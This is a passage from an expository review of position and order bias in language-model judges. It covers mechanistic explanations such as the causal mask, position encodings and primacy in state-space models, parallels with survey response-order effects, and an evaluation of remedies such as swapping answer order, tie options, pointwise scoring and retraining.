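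The first token of a judge's prompt is normally part of the instructions or a marker that opens the text. Both answers come later, so a deep model judge won't necessarily consider only the first one. The relevant question is whether the first answer has more influence than the second after a limited number of layers. The mask tends to give the first answer more influence, but other parts of the model counteract this.

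### Why nearby tokens also count

Most transformers also use a position encoding, which makes the relevance scores depend on where tokens are. The most popular kind, rotary encoding, rotates each token's numbers by an angle proportional to its position. In practice, this tends to give nearby tokens slightly higher scores.

Wu and colleagues also analyse a simpler encoding that subtracts a fixed amount *m* from the score for each token of distance. In a single layer, a token's influence then falls exponentially with distance. Over many layers, however, information from a distant token can reach the current one by many routes through the tokens in between. Apart from constant factors, the influence of a token *x* places back is

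(t + x)! / (t! x!) × e<sup>−mx</sup>,

where t is one less than the number of layers. The first part counts the routes and the second is the penalty for distance. The product is largest near x = t / (e<sup>m</sup> − 1). If *m* is 0.1, the most influential token is about 95 places back when t is 10 and about 285 places back when t is 30. Deeper networks therefore draw more on early text, and a stronger penalty brings the peak closer.

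These theorems leave out residual connections, which add each layer's result to a token's existing value instead of replacing it, so the token keeps part of that value. If each token in the three-token example kept half of its existing value at every layer, the shares after three layers would be 45%, 25% and 30%. The middle token would then have the least influence, which gives the U-shaped pattern that researchers call "lost in the middle".

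*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) derives such profiles from the mask, residual connections and position encodings. With residual connections, influence doesn't have to collapse onto the first token. In 30 combinations of model and dataset, the theory's profiles matched the measured influence of each token with about 85% less error than a version based on attention alone. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a U-shape from just the mask and residual connections, so training data isn't needed to produce one.

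In that second derivation, though, the extra influence at the end comes from the very last token, which in a judge's prompt is usually the end of the instructions or the last word written before the verdict, not the second answer. Both answers can fall in the middle of the U, where the theory gives less reason to expect a large advantage for either.

### What training adds

Wu and colleagues also trained small attention-only networks on a matching task. Each network received eight labeled items and a query, and had to give the label of the item that matched the query. The researchers tested the networks on pairs of sequences with the same content but the correct item in different places, much as a swap test does. Networks trained with the correct item equally likely to appear in any position still did better when it came early. This advantage grew with the number of layers and shrank when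 the networks used position encodings.

Researchers trained networks on data in which the correct item was always first, always in the middle or always last. Networks with position encodings learned to favour whichever position the correct item had held in training. Networks with only a causal mask could learn a bias towards the beginning, but not towards the middle or the end. A U-shaped bias, towards both the beginning and the end, appeared only in networks with position encodings, and only when the correct item was sometimes first and sometimes last in training. The causal mask therefore biases a network towards the beginning by default, but training can override this bias if the network also has position encodings.

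Training could explain why judges lean in different directions even though they typically all use a causal mask. All three judges in *BayesJudge* leaned towards the second summary, while other judges favour the first answer. But the experiments on training used networks with only a few layers and artificial data, and Wu and colleagues note that nobody knows what position biases ordinary text contains.

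Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, connect the two ends of the U to different demands in training. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns. One task was to repeat the whole list in any order, and another was to repeat only the last one to seven words. Models trained on the second task recalled late words best. Models trained on the first usually began their recall with the start of the list, although every word mattered equally and the training targets were in random order. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together recalled both ends of the list better than the middle.

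In the whole-list task, the models remembered nearly every word, so the evidence of primacy is mainly that they started recall at the beginning of the list. This is a weaker effect than remembering the beginning better, and even less like preferring whatever comes first. After the combined training, the Llama model also recalled almost every word, but it tended to start from either end of the list.

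Salvatore and colleagues gave the whole-list task to two other kinds of network. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a running memory, showed strong primacy. T5, an encoder-decoder model, was about equally likely to start anywhere in the list. Its encoder lets each input word draw on the words before and after it. This fits the idea that one-way reading causes primacy, but T5 differs from the other models in other ways too. Comparing otherwise identical models with and without the mask would be a better test.

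They also tested attention sinks, which are early tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. Disrupting the layers with strong sinks removed the primacy effect and reduced recall of the list as a whole, but hardly affected recall of the last few words. Since this disrupted entire layers, it may have removed other things that long-range recall needs.

### Measurements layer by layer

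Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position contributed to the prediction of the next word in four trained models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B. They slid a ten-word window along each text so that every word they analysed occupied every position. The profiles of contribution by position were almost identical across different texts, and even when the researchers scrambled the words (correlations above 0.99). The profiles must therefore come from the models rather than from where writers put important words in those texts.

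In the early layers, the last two of the ten positions accounted for 30% to 40% of the total contribution, compared with the 20% that equal influence would give. That share rose through the layers until nearly all of the contribution came from the final word. The first positions had a small advantage that peaked early.

Rahimi and colleagues measure something different from Wu and colleagues, though their results seem to contradict each other. Wu and colleagues, who found that more layers increase the influence of early tokens, compare whole networks of different depths and trace influence back to the original input. Rahimi and colleagues, who found that recency grows across layers, look at successive layers of one network and measure how much the prediction depends on the numbers stored at each position. A transformer predicts the next word from the numbers stored at the last position, so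 that position must hold everything relevant by the final layer, including information from the first word. Part of the growing recency therefore reflects where the model stores information rather than which words it came from.

### Models without attention

State-space models read a text in order and, instead of using attention, keep a fixed-size summary that they update with each new token. In *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, Morita (2025) trained one called S4 on lists of 64, 128 or 256 random integers, then asked whether particular integers had been on the list. S4 was most accurate for the integers at the beginning. It showed no recency effect, and it was least accurate for the last integers when the question came right after the list.

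S4 was trained on random numbers, so it can't have picked up its primacy from human writing. Primacy therefore requires neither attention nor human text. Reading in one direction isn't enough to produce it, since an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, was equally accurate for every position in the same test. The recurrent network that Salvatore and colleagues trained did show primacy, but it had to produce a list rather than recognise items.

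*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) studied two trained language models built on Mamba, a newer state-space design. The models read a list of statements such as "Mike likes Todd" and then had to complete one of them. They did best with statements at the beginning and end of the list. Some channels in the larger model's memory kept early information for a long time. Blocking these channels when the first statement arrived sharply reduced recall of it, while blocking the same number of random channels had little effect. This is stronger evidence than a U-shaped accuracy curve because it shows that recall of the first statement depends on a specific part of the model.

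### Human memory for lists

People also remember the beginning and end of a list best. Early items reach long-term memory partly because people silently repeat them, and Morita points out that the models in that study had no equivalent of this repetition. Transformers don't need one because the whole prompt remains available to them, and they recognised the integers perfectly in the hardest version of the task that Morita could run.

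Salvatore and colleagues suggest that people and models both adapt to what they have to retrieve, since recent information is often needed again and some tasks require all the information. That could be true even if the mechanisms were completely different. But the similarity between the human and model curves is weak evidence for it, because the causal mask and residual connections can also produce a U-shape before any training.

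Testing whether the same interventions change both curves in the same way is more informative. Airlangga and colleagues inserted random tokens between the list and the question, and recall fell, especially for the most recent items. The human recency effect also fades after a delay. Unlike humans, however, S4 had poor recall of the items it had just processed.

Even a close match would not explain much about surveys, because respondents rarely have to choose from lists so long that they forget items. Human habits could affect models directly if writers tend to put important information at the beginning and end of a text, since models may then learn to look for it there. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility but tested it only with artificial sequences.

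### Place or label?

None of these explanations applies to a judge that prefers the letter A itself. The mask and position encodings concern where a token is, while a preference for a letter could arise because some labels are more common in the training text. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work on multiple-choice questions as finding that models favour certain positions, and gives a preference for "A" as the example. If A always labels the first option, that could equally be a preference for the letter.

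Morita found the same problem in the published code of an earlier test, in which a language model chose from a numbered list. The descriptions appeared in random order, but the list was always numbered in order from 1. The apparent primacy effect could therefore have been a preference for low numbers, which occur more often in text than high ones.

If a swap test always calls the first answer A, a judge's preference for a letter can hide which place it prefers. Let *c* be the bonus for being called A, and let *q* and *b* be the quality gap and first-place bonus used earlier. The log-odds of choosing the first answer are *q* + *b* + *c* with the usual labels and *q* + *b* − *c* when the first answer is called B. A judge with a *b* of −0.2 and a *c* of 0.6 slightly prefers second place. Given two equally good answers, it still leans towards the first by 0.4 with the usual labels, but it leans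 towards the second by 0.8 when the labels are exchanged.

Language models seem to have preferences for both labels and positions. Claude-v1 followed the assistants' names, while the nine models that answered World Values Survey questions favoured whichever answer came last, even though each answer kept its number. But these results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show how much each preference affects a given judge.

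### Altering a judge's verdict

Studies of recall can't show which answer a judge will prefer, because if a judge retains more of the first answer, its verdict may reflect more of that answer's strengths or more of its mistakes. To find out what causes an order effect in verdicts, researchers have to change the calculation that produces the verdicts.

Wang and colleagues changed how a model processes the answer pairs in RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better. They let the model use each answer when processing the other, and assigned position numbers by the answers' relevance to the text being processed instead of their order of appearance. They prove that the output then can't depend on the order. The proof doesn't cover labels, so a judge could still favour an answer because it is labelled A.

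The experiment shows that order affects the verdict through the mask and the position encodings. It doesn't show that these parts create the preference, because a model that learned the preference in training would also need them to tell which answer came first. Similarly, hiding the order of names on a ballot would stop voters from favouring the first name, whatever their reason for favouring it.

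Another intervention in the same study gives a better idea of the direction. Wang and colleagues suggest that the mask favours distant text, and so the first answer, while rotary encoding favours nearby text, and so the second. They changed two judges so that the second answer could not attend to the first, but kept the position encodings the same. If they are right, this should move both judges towards the second answer. The table gives the order shift d for the better answer, calculated from their accuracy figures.

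| Judge and questions | d with normal attention | d with the answers kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, all questions | −1.2 | +9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, reasoning questions | −14.3 | +23.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, all questions | −1.8 | −9.1 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, reasoning questions | −7.8 | −16.6 |

When the mask kept the answers apart, Llama moved towards the second answer, as the suggestion implies, but Qwen moved further towards the first. The mask also made both judges less accurate, which isn't surprising because their training had not prepared them for it.

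The effect of model size is also less regular than the theory suggests. Larger models usually have more layers, so they should lean more towards the first answer. In the Qwen 1.5 family, the models with 1.8 and 4 billion parameters had shifts of +29.9 and +47.1 points, while the model with 110 billion had a shift of −11.5. But the 32-billion model had almost no lean, and the two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, had nearly identical shifts of −1.2 and −1.5. The two smallest Qwen models were also barely better than chance at picking the better answer, so the order of the answers may have largely determined their choices.

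Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, searched 41 open-weight judges for the components that carry position bias. Each layer of a transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Removing the few heads that contributed most to position bias reduced the gap between the two orders by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads selected on one set of questions also reduced the gap by 51% on others. Position bias in these judges therefore depends partly on specific heads that work similarly across tasks, though about half of the bias or more usually remained after their removal. The result doesn't show whether those heads got their role from training or from the model's basic design.

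The researchers also tested whether judges contain information that their verdicts don't reflect, which bears on whether order effects come from a lack of information. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict people's preferences from a judge's internal numbers. On LLMBar, whose adversarial questions make the worse answer look better, the judges' verdicts averaged over both orders agreed with people 45.6% of the time. The probe agreed with people 84.6% of the time, and this fell to 68.6% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features.

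So a judge can give the wrong verdict even though information about the better answer is present inside it. But averaging over both orders had already cancelled the position bias in those verdicts, so the remaining errors had other causes, such as a preference for longer answers. On JudgeBench, where many judges often flip their verdicts, the probe did no better than the averaged verdicts, at about 54% to 55%. Those judges may have lacked the information. Running the probe only on pairs where the verdict flips would test more directly whether a lack of information makes judges follow the order. If the probe could identify the better answer on those pairs, a lack of information would not be the cause.

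## Which remedies carry over from surveys to model judges

Whatever causes a judge's bias towards one position, researchers can cancel it in the totals, identify the verdicts that depend on it, make the choice so easy that the bias rarely affects the verdict, or try to remove it. Some survey remedies are more powerful with model judges because a model can answer the same question repeatedly, with the options in any order, while survey respondents answer each question once. Other remedies rely on a respondent's motivation and may not work on a model.

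### Rotating the options

Holbrook and colleagues' first recommendation is that survey organisations should routinely rotate the order of the options. They say that the vast majority don't, although Gallup does.

Rotation balances the totals, but Krosnick and Alwin warned that each person's answer would still be distorted, so the bias becomes random error. Their data indicate how large that error might be. They fitted a model in which one underlying value, self-direction as opposed to conformity, partly explains which of the 13 qualities people chose. For "is considerate of others", the variance that the model couldn't explain rose from 0.54 when the quality was near the bottom of the card to 0.70 when it was near the top. For "is a good student", it rose from 0.53 to 0.67. Some people apparently chose these qualities because of where they appeared on the card, not because of their own values.

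In the worked example of 1,000 pairs, rotating the answers showed that the judge's verdict depended on their order in 200 pairs. The judge chose whichever answer came first in 150 of these and whichever came second in 50. Of the remaining pairs, X won 480 in both orders and Y won 320.

| Rule | Verdicts needed | X's result | Treatment of the 200 flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X always first | 1,000 | 63% | 150 go to X, 50 to Y |
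| X always second | 1,000 | 53% | 50 go to X, 150 to Y |
| Random order for each pair | 1,000 | 58% on average | Chance decides each one |
| Both orders, half credit for a split | 2,000 | 58% | 100 go to each |
| Both orders, a split counts as a tie | 2,000 | 60% of decided pairs | Left out |

Random order estimates X's overall share nearly as well as a full swap with half as many verdicts, since chance in assigning the orders moves the share by only about 0.7 points either way. A developer with plenty of questions would do better still to use the 2,000 verdicts on 2,000 different pairs, each in random order. The standard error of X's share would then be about 1.1 points, compared with 1.4 for swapping 1,000 pairs.

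Randomizing the order does not make individual verdicts more reliable. A fifth of them would have changed if the judge had seen the answers in the other order, and the only way to identify those is to run each comparison in both orders.

Swapping the order leaves open how to score the pairs whose verdicts flip. Giving half credit assumes that these pairs would split evenly if order had no influence, and leaving them out assumes that they would split 60 to 40 like the rest. The judge may instead slightly favor X in nearly all of them, which can show up in its probabilities but not in its verdicts. If it gives X a 90% chance of winning when X comes first and a 40% chance when X comes second, the two verdicts conflict, but the average is 65% for X.

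Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the two ways of combining a model's judgments from both answer orders. Llama 3.1 8B could choose either answer or a tie. When they combined its two verdicts, it was right 56.7% of the time on RewardBench, with ties counting as half right. When they averaged the probabilities first and then took the likelier verdict, it was right 73.1% of the time. GPT-4o gained only 0.3 percentage points from the same change.

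Averaging the probabilities changes the result only when the two orders give different verdicts, so Llama's whole gain came from those pairs. If they had all counted as ties before, the averaged probabilities must have favoured the better answer on at least 66% of them. So this small model's probabilities contained some information about which answer was better, even where order decided its verdict.

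The usual method is still to judge each pair in both orders and count split verdicts as ties. Soumik (2026) tested it in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies* (not the paper by Shi and colleagues with the same main title). On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points, but the gain was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Soumik concludes that position bias is now negligible in the five judges tested, because none favored either position by more than 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1, when the two answers were identical. Identical answers are a poor test, since some judges call them ties but still favor one position when the answers differ. Flash's gain from swapping amounts to a net 19 of the 400 comparisons, which could hardly have happened if order had little effect on its verdicts.

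The tie rule, which records a tie when the judge names a different winner in each order, raises agreement with people only if they call a tie on more than one-third of such pairs. If people call a tie on a share *t* of these pairs, recording a tie matches them *t* of the time, while a single verdict matches them (1 − *t*)/2 of the time, averaged over the two orders.

Rotating the order of the options works as well for model judges' totals as it does for survey totals. Asking a judge the same question again with the options swapped also identifies which answers changed with the order, which a pollster can't learn from rotation.

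### Offering a way out

A "no opinion" option gives people without a view an alternative to picking an answer by its position. But people who would have to think to work out their view can also choose it to avoid the effort. Holbrook and colleagues class this as another form of satisficing and cite evidence that it becomes more common late in an interview. Their own experiments can't show whether the option would reduce recency effects, because none of the 548 questions included it.

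The counterpart for a judge is the tie, and it has a similar drawback. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, measured this drawback for a different bias, judges' tendency to favour answers that display citations. They built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the same correct conclusion, but the one that displayed citations omitted or weakened a step of the reasoning. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The researchers then gave judges five prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to a strict prompt that required ties.

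With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer every time. With the strictest prompt, they chose it 2% and 11% of the time, respectively, and nearly always called a tie instead. That prompt was deliberately extreme, but a milder one that told judges to put correctness first still reduced Claude's figure to 71.5%. With this prompt, Claude called 42 of the 100 pairs ties, while people had called only five of those 42 ties. The judges still recognised plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time, so a test of obvious errors would not have shown this drop.

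Claude judged each pair in both orders, and 28.5% of its 200 verdicts were ties. If the 42 pairs are those it called a tie in at least one order, it called 15 of them ties in both orders and 27 in only one. A tie option can therefore change the form of the order effect, so that swapping the answers turns a win into a tie instead of changing the winner.

A judge is right to call a tie when people can't choose between the two answers either. On another set of pairs, where people nearly always saw a tie, the same strict prompts led the judges to agree with them. Zhao and colleagues call such ties calibrated. To check whether a judge's ties are calibrated, a developer needs human votes both on equal pairs and on pairs with small but real differences.

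Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the task. The model first reduced each answer to a record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, leaving out the citations, and then compared the records in a separate call. With this method, the commercial judges chose the complete answer at least 97% of the time, at five to six times the price. Some of the judging may have happened in the first call, since noting that an answer lacks a step partly decides the comparison.

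There is little reason to use a tie option to reduce order effects. In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests on RewardBench, adding the option raised the average gap between Llama 3.1 8B's judgments in the two orders from 0.36 to 0.68. Llama's accuracy also fell slightly, from 74.2% to 73.2%. GPT-4o's gap stayed at about 0.09. A developer who needs ties would do better to record one whenever the two orders produce conflicting verdicts.

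### Simpler questions and shorter comparisons

Holbrook and colleagues advise researchers to use plain words, because hard wording increased recency effects among people with less schooling. They note that designers rarely calculate how hard their questions are to read. They also recommend short questionnaires, though order effects appeared even in Gallup's interviews, which averaged 18 minutes or less. Krosnick and Alwin suggest shortening the list of answer options.

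Shortening the list of options has a counterpart for model judges, but shortening the questionnaire doesn't when the judge gets every comparison in a fresh prompt. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o rank six MT-Bench answers in one prompt, either directly or after first deciding every pair. They measured position bias as the correlation between how far apart two answers were in the prompt and how the judge compared them. Deciding pairs first lowered this correlation from 0.056 to 0.033, but it also lowered agreement with people from 86.8% to 80.8%.

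Shortening the list of options doesn't always reduce position bias in model judges, though a survey researcher might expect it to. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* tested judges that pick a score from a written rubric, using rubrics with two, three, five and nine scores. In five of the six judges, position bias was weakest with three or five scores and strongest with two or nine.

Zhao and colleagues' two-step method is closer to the advice about plain language, because it strips each answer down to what the judge needs to compare. It worked well against the influence of citations. It is unclear whether it would also reduce order effects, and any reduction could depend on the judge, as the benefit of plain wording depended on respondents' schooling in the Gallup polls.

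### Appeals for care

Some survey remedies are meant to increase respondents' motivation. Krosnick and Alwin proposed, as an idea for others to test, telling respondents that a question is difficult and needs extra concentration. Survey researchers have also asked people to commit to answering carefully, a method that Kalton and Schuman's review discusses alongside instructions and feedback.

The simplest remedy for judges is an instruction to ignore the order. GPT-4 was given this instruction but still chose whichever answer about Japanese etiquette came first. Instructions to ignore citations worked almost too well in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The difference may be that a judge can identify a citation in the text and discount it, while nothing in either answer shows that the judge's preference would change if the answers swapped places.

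Asking the judge to explain its reasons before giving a verdict is another way to encourage care. If judges satisfice, this should weaken their order effects. Wang, Zhang and Choi measured the gap between a judge's preferences in the two orders, with and without a brief explanation first. They averaged the gaps and the squares of the gaps, which give more weight to large ones. The table covers the version in which the judge names the better answer.

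| Judge and benchmark | Average gap, with reasons | Average gap, without | Average squared gap, with reasons | Average squared gap, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.086 | 0.087 | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.108 | 0.132 | 0.100 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 0.357 | 0.329 | 0.193 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 0.312 | 0.355 | 0.174 | 0.172 |

When the judges gave no reasons, the average gap sometimes rose and sometimes fell, but the squared gap always fell. When GPT-4o gave reasons on RewardBench, its average and squared gaps were almost equal. If gaps run from 0 to 1, this means nearly all of them were either 0 or 1, so for nearly every pair, order either made no difference or completely reversed the verdict. Without reasons, the average gap was the same but came from smaller shifts in probability across more pairs, which lowered the squared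 gap.

Wang, Zhang and Choi's explanation is that a model commits to one line of argument as it writes, then gives a near-certain verdict. A slight initial lean can therefore become a full reversal. Lowering the temperature had a similar effect on Qwen's evenly split votes.

Leaving out the reasons makes weaker judges less accurate. Llama's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 74.2% to 68.6%. The accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench, which is worse than guessing. GPT-4o gained about two points on one benchmark and lost about one on the other.

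These were short explanations by models from 2024, and longer reasoning may work differently. Qwen 3 4B was more consistent on average with its reasoning on. Reasoning can also improve a judge in ways unrelated to order. In Soumik's tests, step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 7.3 points, or by 11.5 when combined with a scoring rubric and a swap. This evidence suggests that asking for reasons can improve some judges' verdicts but does not replace swapping the answers.

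### One item at a time

If respondents fail to consider every option on a card, a researcher can ask them to rate each one separately. Krosnick and Alwin decided against this, partly because their earlier research had found drawbacks in ratings. One difficulty is that someone who rates honesty, good manners and responsibility as equally desirable hasn't said which matters most. Rating items separately doesn't remove every order effect either, since German respondents rated drinks differently depending on whether vodka or beer came first.

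Scoring answers separately isolates them more completely with a model judge than with a survey respondent, because the judge can score each answer in its own prompt, with no earlier answer in its context. Of the survey remedies listed, only this one removes the order of the answers entirely.

Scoring each answer separately makes some judges less accurate. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that GPT-4o did best on RewardBench when it compared answers directly (90.5%, against 88.0% for separate scores), while Llama 3.1 8B did better with separate scores (79.3%, against 74.2%). The researchers think a judge has to be fairly capable to benefit from seeing both answers.

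Like survey respondents, judges also tend to give different items the same rating. On a scale from 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely score was the same for both answers on 17% of pairs, and Llama's was the same on 35%. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, can often break these ties. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the other a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. On the tied pairs, comparing averages picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

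Scoring answers one at a time introduces a new order effect, because the rubric's scores are also listed in an order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* rearranged a five-point rubric so that each score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time. When scoring summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 27.8% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time.

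They again used rotation as the remedy, averaging the results over ten orders made by moving the scores round in a circle forwards and backwards. To separate the benefit of rotation from that of averaging, they compared this with ten runs in one fixed order. Rotation raised GPT-OSS-20B's correlation with human ratings by about 0.08 on both datasets that included such ratings. For GPT-OSS-120B, which had little bias, the gain was about 0.02, and on one dataset it could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that rotation improves agreement with people only when a judge is strongly biased.

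That makes sense, because removing a bias doesn't necessarily change which answers score highest. If a preference for the last place on the rubric raised every answer's score by half a point, the correlation with human ratings would stay the same. Removing the bias improves agreement only if the bias affects some answers more than others.

Ten random orders did as well as the ten balanced orders in nearly every test. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%. Scoring each criterion in a separate prompt would also avoid any effect of the order of the criteria.

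### Asking before listing the options

Order effects were weakest in the Gallup questions that sounded complete before the interviewer read the options. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that questionnaire designers may do better to ask for the judgment in general terms before offering any answers. They also note that open questions tend to produce more reliable and valid data than closed ones. But they couldn't rule out that the order effects looked weak only because opposite shifts cancelled out.

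A judge can do something similar by answering the question itself before it sees the two answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own independent solution as a reference, its failures in grading mathematics problems fell from 14 out of 20 to 3. These were grading errors, not flips, but if order mainly decides pairs that look close to the judge, a reference that makes one answer look clearly wrong should reduce flips as well.

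A reference doesn't guarantee consistency. The workers in Koo and colleagues' experiment had one and still changed their choice on at least a fifth of pairs. If the judge's own answer is wrong, it could also lead the judge to prefer the same wrong answer in both orders. The flip rate would then fall while the verdicts got worse, so a trial of this remedy has to measure accuracy too.

At least for model judges, a swap test can resolve Holbrook and colleagues' doubt, because opposite shifts raise the flip rate even when they cancel out in the average.

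### Repeating a comparison

Developers often repeat a comparison and take the majority vote. This reduces randomness, but if the answers are always shown in the same order, it amplifies any bias toward one position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a majority vote of three will pick it 65% of the time, because 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. With more votes, the figure approaches 100%.

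Splitting the repeats between the two orders avoids this and also lets us measure the judge's position bias on a single pair. Suppose X wins 90 of 100 trials when shown first and 60 of 100 when shown second. Its log-odds of winning are ln(90/10) = 2.20 and ln(60/40) = 0.41. Half their sum, 1.30, is the judge's preference for X with the effect of position removed, and half their difference, 0.90, is the bonus for coming first. A preference of 1.30 corresponds to a 79% chance of winning, slightly more than the 75% of trials X won across both orders.

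### Estimating the lean from many pairs

A developer with thousands of comparisons doesn't need to repeat each one. Cai and colleagues give each item a score and model the log-odds of X beating Y as the difference between the two scores, plus the judge's lean *b* if X comes first, or minus *b* if Y does. They fit the scores and the lean together, then rank the items by their scores alone.

Averaging the two orders to remove *b* distorts the gaps between items. Suppose that, in log-odds, *b* is 2, X is better than Y by 1, and Y is better than Z by 1. Averaged over both orders, X beats Y 61% of the time, and Y beats Z equally often, so each gap becomes 0.45. X should then beat Z by 0.90, but the averaged win rate is 74%, or 1.05. No single set of scores fits all three results, so a ranking model fitted to averaged verdicts will be slightly wrong.

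Estimating *b* requires the order to vary. If a leaderboard compares each new model only with one fixed baseline and always shows the new model's answer first, the log-odds are always the new model's score, minus the baseline's, plus *b*. Raising *b* by 0.4 and lowering every new model's score by 0.4 gives the same predictions, so no number of verdicts can separate the two. The ranking of the new models is unaffected, because they all get the same bonus, but these verdicts can't establish whether any of them is better than the baseline.

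Cai and colleagues give an exact test for whether the design can separate *b* from the scores. First, a chain of comparisons must link every item to every other. Second, at least one chain that returns to its starting item must have a nonzero total, where each step adds 1 if the item being left was shown first and subtracts 1 if it was shown second. Showing a single pair in both orders meets the second condition, since that loop has a total of 2.

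A judge without order effects may still not share people's preferences. To address this, Cai and colleagues add a small number of human comparisons. Scoring 30 items from human votes alone means estimating 29 separate numbers. Cai and colleagues instead find the preferences that the judges have in common and use the human votes to estimate how far people share them, which can take as little as one number. This works well when human votes are scarce. With more votes, any real mismatch between judges and people eventually matters more than sampling error, so the method has to give the human votes more weight.

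### When bias looks like quality

The same approach fails for biases, such as a preference for long answers, that depend on the answer itself rather than its position. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* proves that extra comparisons can't help. If every long answer were better by some amount and the judge's bonus for length were smaller by the same amount, the probability of every verdict would stay the same. In tests on 48 sets of real verdicts, different values of the length bonus fitted the data equally well, and 26 times as many comparisons made it no easier to tell which value was correct.

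Standard software can still estimate the length bonus, but only by assuming that length and quality are unrelated and treating any association between them as bias. To see when this is safe, the researchers built sets of 30 factual answers from true and false statements and added empty but authoritative-sounding phrases to some of them, regardless of quality. The task was to find the best five answers in each set. The correction raised the share of these found using Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts from 50% to 82%. For a simulated judge with no bias, it lowered the share from 86% to 79%.

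Outside such an experiment, long answers are often better because they contain more. The correction did harm once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold, which was between 0.22 and 0.60 depending on the set-up. It helped on LLMBar, which contains worse answers that look attractive, and hurt on SummEval.

Rotating the names on a ballot likewise can't show whether people vote for a candidate called Adams because they like the candidate or because they like the name.

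One solution is to get trusted labels for a few answers and apply the correction only if it improves agreement with them. With at least ten such labels, the researchers' test never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, though they can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%. Another is to write the same answer at two lengths and have the judge compare both versions with other answers. Like swapping the order of two answers, this is meant to change the suspect feature while keeping the content the same. It is harder to get right than swapping, though, because shortening an answer may remove something of value.

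### Retraining the judge

A polling organisation could in principle train respondents to ignore the order of options, but those respondents would no longer represent the public, whose opinions the survey is meant to measure. A model judge is only a measuring instrument, so developers are free to change it.

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) retrained Qwen3-VL-8B in three stages. They taught it to follow an explicit rubric, then trained it on pairs of good and bad judgments in which they had varied features such as the order, length and format of the answers. Finally, they rewarded it when the scores it gave answers separately agreed with its direct comparisons. The model's agreement with people on one set of human-labelled comparisons rose from 69.6% to 76.8%.

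The stage aimed at order and format accounts for little of that gain, since agreement was still 75.7% without it. Leaving it out made more difference on the researchers' own benchmark, where the score fell from 71.5% to 68.2%, but that benchmark came from the same process as the training data.

Agreement with people is also an indirect measure of success, since a judge can agree with them more often and still change its verdict on just as many pairs when the answers are swapped. The judge may learn to ignore order only on the kinds of answers it trained on. Order effects can vary by task, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a much larger one on summaries than on MT-Bench. Swap tests before and after retraining, on tasks left out of the training, would show how much of the order effect it removes.
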